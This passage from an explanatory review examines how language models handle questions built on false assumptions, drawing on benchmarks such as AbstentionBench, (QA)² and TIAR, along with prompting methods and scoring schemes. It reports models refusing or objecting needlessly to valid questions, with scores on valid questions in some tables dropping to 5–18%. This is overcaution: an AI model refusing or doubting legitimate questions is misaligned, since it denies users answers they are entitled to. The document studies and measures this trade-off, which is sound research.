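In those tests, GPT-4o gave only verdicts, not answers. In a working system, each false alarm could lead to an answer that wrongly corrects the person asking. Two other studies graded full answers to the questions in (QA)², which is closer to how a system would behave. One measured how often models decline to answer a question as asked, and the other measured how looking for false assumptions affects a system's answers to valid questions.

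### What counts as abstaining

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models on 20 datasets. The datasets cover six situations in which a model shouldn't give a straight answer, such as when nobody knows the answer or the question leaves out a necessary detail. (QA)², listed as "QAQA", is in the false-premise group. Only its false-assumption questions are labeled "should abstain".

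Abstaining here includes saying "I don't know", refusing, expressing doubt and giving a correction. If someone asks when Marie Curie discovered uranium, "I'm not sure" earns the same credit as "She didn't; Martin Klaproth did". When asked the QAQA question "when is game of thrones coming to netflix?", Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, replied that the series was not scheduled to move and that HBO Max held the American rights. This reply counts as abstaining, though it probably tells the asker everything they wanted to know.

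Wrong corrections, such as GPT-3.5's reply about Muhammad Ali's fight, also count as abstentions, because an answer's accuracy doesn't matter under the grading instructions. A high abstention score on QAQA therefore doesn't show that a model identifies the fault in a question.

In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) criticise (QA)² for including questions whose labels can become outdated, like the one about Netflix. They cite "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" and consider the dataset less suitable for testing false premises that stay false.

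An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each answer as an abstention or not. Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 answers, used half of them to develop the judge and tested it on the rest. The judge matched the human labels 88% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and identified 83% of the abstentions. The 300 answers came from 26 datasets and parts of datasets, so probably only about a dozen answered QAQA questions.

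The judge's prompt also includes the question's reference label, with a warning that it may be wrong. If the judge follows the label in unclear cases, it will count too many abstentions as correct and miss some needless ones.

### Recall, precision and reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues report two main measures of abstention:

- **Recall** is the share of "should abstain" questions on which the model abstained.
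- **Precision** is the share of the model's abstentions that were on "should abstain" questions.

If a model abstains on 60 of 100 false-assumption questions and 5 of 100 valid ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60/65, or 92%. A model that abstained on all 200 would have 100% recall but only 50% precision.

OpenAI's o1 had higher recall than GPT-4o on QAQA, but GPT-4o had the higher average across all the datasets, 69% to 66%. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%. Model size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 averaging 66% at 8 billion parameters and 68% at 405 billion. The 8-billion version's recall was 53% on the false-premise group, which includes QAQA.

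The best-known result of *AbstentionBench* is that training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from two models, each compared with the model it was built from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. These drops are 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% is an average in percentage points. The relative drops were 30% and 39%.

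The average covers all the datasets, so it is weak evidence about (QA)². Many questions in the other datasets are unanswerable because information is missing. In one, the model has to work out how fast a ladder slides down a wall, but the researchers had removed the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 noticed this and tried several lengths, then chose one of the multiple-choice answers anyway. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to invent a missing number, but in (QA)² it might help the model remember that Curie did not discover uranium.

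The evidence on false assumptions is more favourable to reasoning. o1 led on QAQA, and Sathyanathan and colleagues found a modest advantage for reasoning models on other questions. However, o1 and GPT-4o may differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them is less informative than comparing a model with its own base. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, with reasoning on and off. On (QA)², it fully corrected 40% of false assumptions with reasoning and 39% without.

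### Two reasons to abstain

A model can abstain because it has low confidence in its answer or because it detects a problem with the question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained small models to abstain for the first reason. During training, the model tries each question eight times, earning +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. To encourage abstention on questions the model tends to get wrong, the method adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for each abstention, where p is the share of correct answers among the attempts that didn't abstain. With one correct and five wrong answers, p is 1/6 and the bonus is 0.67. When more than half the answers are correct, the bonus becomes a penalty.

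Pan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 656 questions, all of which had answers. Even so, they report that its precision on QAQA was 90.3%, higher than that of the much larger commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.2. Precision alone doesn't show how many false assumptions the model missed.

Low confidence may be a poor signal that a question contains a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) studied models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from three families. The models' confidence in an answer indicated whether the answer was right, but not whether the question could be answered. On naturally occurring false presuppositions, classifiers trained on the models' outputs scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A separate classifier that read the models' internal activity recovered much of the missing information. If this holds for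 larger models, a system that abstains whenever its confidence is low will still answer many questions with false assumptions, because a model can be confident about the date of an event that never happened.

### Test questions in training data

(QA)² has been public since December 2022, so later models may have been trained on its questions and labels. This would raise a model's score without making it better at handling new questions. Kirichenko and colleagues warn of this risk for their whole benchmark, which has no private test set. They name one known case, in which the Tülu developers trained their models on part of CoCoNot, another of the 20 datasets.

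These studies contain no comparable evidence for (QA)², and leakage would be hard to recognise. A model that correctly answers where the *Titanic* was built may have learned it from the dataset or from any of thousands of web pages. Leakage matters most when comparing an old model with a new one, and less when comparing two methods on the same model, since both methods start from the same training data.

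### The cost to valid questions

Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% on most datasets, which suggests that models rarely abstained needlessly. Newer models vary far more. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with abstaining as an option. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised these rates by only 5 points on average, so abstention depended much more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available.

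Wang and colleagues examined needless objections on (QA)² itself. They tested five models on four benchmarks, with methods that included the following:

- **Direct answer:** the model simply answers the question.
- **PreWoMe:** the model lists the presuppositions, writes feedback on them and then answers.
- **Extract and check:** the model lists the presuppositions and checks each one, and the final prompt names any that failed.
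- **Detect, then answer:** the model says whether the question contains a false assumption. If it says yes, the next prompt states that there is at least one and asks for an explanation.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers on two matching scales:

| Score | Question with a false assumption | Question with valid assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores or repeats the false claim | Says or implies that the question contains a false claim |
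| 2 | Gives no clear correction, or a misleading one | Answers in part, but mostly expresses needless doubt |
| 3 | Doubts the claim without rejecting it | Neither rejects the question nor answers it |
| 4 | Rejects the claim, with small errors in the explanation | Answers, with minor needless caveats |
| 5 | Rejects the claim and explains why it is false | Answers directly |

Three graduate students also scored 150 answers, some of them to (QA)² questions. The researchers compared each student's scores and the judge's with the average of the other two students' scores. The judge was at least as close to that average as the student in 86–93% of cases, so its scores are about as trustworthy as a student's.

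The scale for valid questions doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a model that confidently gives the wrong year gets a 5. Scores on valid questions therefore measure only how well a system avoids needless objections.

The next table gives the percentage of answers on (QA)² that scored 5, first for false-assumption questions and then for valid ones. The models received all the text the researchers had collected from the annotators' links. The table excludes unreadable answers, which smaller models gave more often with so much text.

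| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85 / 99 | 30 / 73 | 28 / 77 | 32 / 78 |
| PreWoMe | 92 / 96 | 59 / 23 | 33 / 79 | 27 / 38 |
| Extract and check | 88 / 93 | 54 / 13 | 48 / 50 | 34 / 43 |
| Detect, then answer | 90 / 18 | 58 / 14 | 45 / 5 | 39 / 8 |

Compared with direct answers, the other methods did better on false-assumption questions in 11 of 12 cases and worse on valid questions in 11 of 12. The size of the trade-off varied greatly. With PreWoMe, Gemini gained 7 points on false-assumption questions and lost 3 on valid ones, whereas Llama gained 29 and lost 50.

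"Detect, then answer" lowered scores on valid questions the most for three of the four models, and for Llama it scored only a point higher on them than "extract and check". Without supporting text, Gemini scored 96% on false-assumption questions but 12% on valid ones. The second prompt probably worsens the problem, because after the model wrongly detects a false assumption, this prompt states that one exists and the model has to find it.

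Wang and colleagues also used a program to rewrite Gemini's instructions. With web search on, direct answers scored 82% on false-assumption questions and 99% on valid ones. Instructions tuned only on false-assumption questions raised the first score to 94% but lowered the second to 84%. Instructions tuned on both kinds scored 83% and 98%, which removed almost all of the drop on valid questions but also almost all of the gain on false-assumption ones.

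They attribute the trade-off to the weak fact-checking they measured on Syn-(QA)² and on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini accepted at most a third of the true assumptions, even with web search. Results on (QA)² also support this explanation indirectly. When Gemini checked its own list of assumptions against four retrieved passages, it scored 89% on false-assumption questions and 94% on valid ones. When MiniCheck did the checking instead, with everything else unchanged, the scores were 90% and 68%.

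### Weighting by how common false assumptions are

An average over the whole of (QA)² gives both kinds of question equal weight. Wang and colleagues argue that the weights should reflect what people really ask. If P is the share of questions with false assumptions, and F and T are a method's average scores on false-assumption and valid questions, the expected score is

V = P × F + (1 − P) × T.

In an invented example, Method A rarely objects and scores 2.0 on false-assumption questions and 4.9 on valid ones. Method B objects often and scores 4.5 and 3.0, respectively.

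| Share with false assumptions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.45 | 3.75 |
| 13% | 4.52 | 3.20 |

B scores higher on a balanced benchmark, but A wins by a wide margin when 13% of the questions have questionable assumptions. If P is the share of such questions, the two tie when A's advantage on valid questions, 1.9 × (1 − P), equals B's advantage on the others, 2.5 × P. This happens at P = 1.9/4.4, or about 43%.

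Wang and colleagues found that when 13% of questions have false assumptions, direct answering had the best expected score on all four benchmarks. With Gemini on (QA)², PreWoMe gains 7 points on questions with false assumptions and loses 3 on the others, so the two effects cancel out when 30% of questions have false assumptions. PreWoMe gives more top-scoring answers than direct answering above that share and fewer below it.

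The same weighting also lowers precision. The model trained by Pan and colleagues has a precision of 90.3% on a balanced test, so about one in ten of its abstentions is on a valid question. If only 13% of questions had false assumptions and the model abstained at the same rate on each kind of question, its precision would fall to 58%, and about two in five abstentions would be on valid questions.

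### Where the 13% comes from

The estimate comes from 100 questions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One researcher labelled randomly chosen messages that ended in a question mark until there were 100, skipping any that were not in English or that the researcher couldn't judge. Two other annotators then each labelled a different 50, so every question had two labels. The two labels agreed for 85% of the questions, so there were more disagreements than questions with false assumptions.

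With 13 cases out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%, even if every label is right, which is still well below the break-even points of 30% and 43%. But skipping questions that required specialist knowledge may have made the estimate too low, because people are more likely to be mistaken about subjects they don't know. Wang and colleagues note that the share may be higher in medicine and law.

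They also contrast their 13% with the 21% that Kim and colleagues reported in 2021. The 21% is a share of unanswerable questions only, which is equivalent to about a tenth of all queries, so the two estimates are close, although one concerns chatbots and the other a search engine.

### When one error is worse than the other

The expected score penalises a missed false assumption and a needless objection equally, which favours systems that never object. Such a system would score 1 on every false-assumption question and 5 on every valid one. If 13% of questions contain false assumptions, its expected score would be 4.48 out of 5, almost as high as method A's.

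A real model shows the same problem. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model for app developers. It confidently answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions and needlessly refused 0.7% of 150 ordinary ones. If false-premise questions made up 13% of the total, the model would avoid both errors on about 90% of all questions, even though most of the false premises would mislead it.

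If missing a false assumption does more harm than objecting needlessly, it should count for more. With false assumptions in 13% of questions, Method B would match A if each point lost on those questions counted about five times as much as a point lost on a valid one. For Gemini on (QA)², PreWoMe would match direct answers at a ratio of about three. A straight answer could badly hurt someone who asks for the dose of a drug that doesn't treat their illness, while a needless objection might waste a minute of their time. For a question about a television series, the needless objection may well be worse.

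Changing the penalty for errors can also change how real models rank. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored eight models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and a penalty for a wrong answer. o1-preview came first when the penalty was 1 point but fell to fifth when it was 2 points, behind Claude 3 Sonnet, which had left 75% of the questions unanswered.
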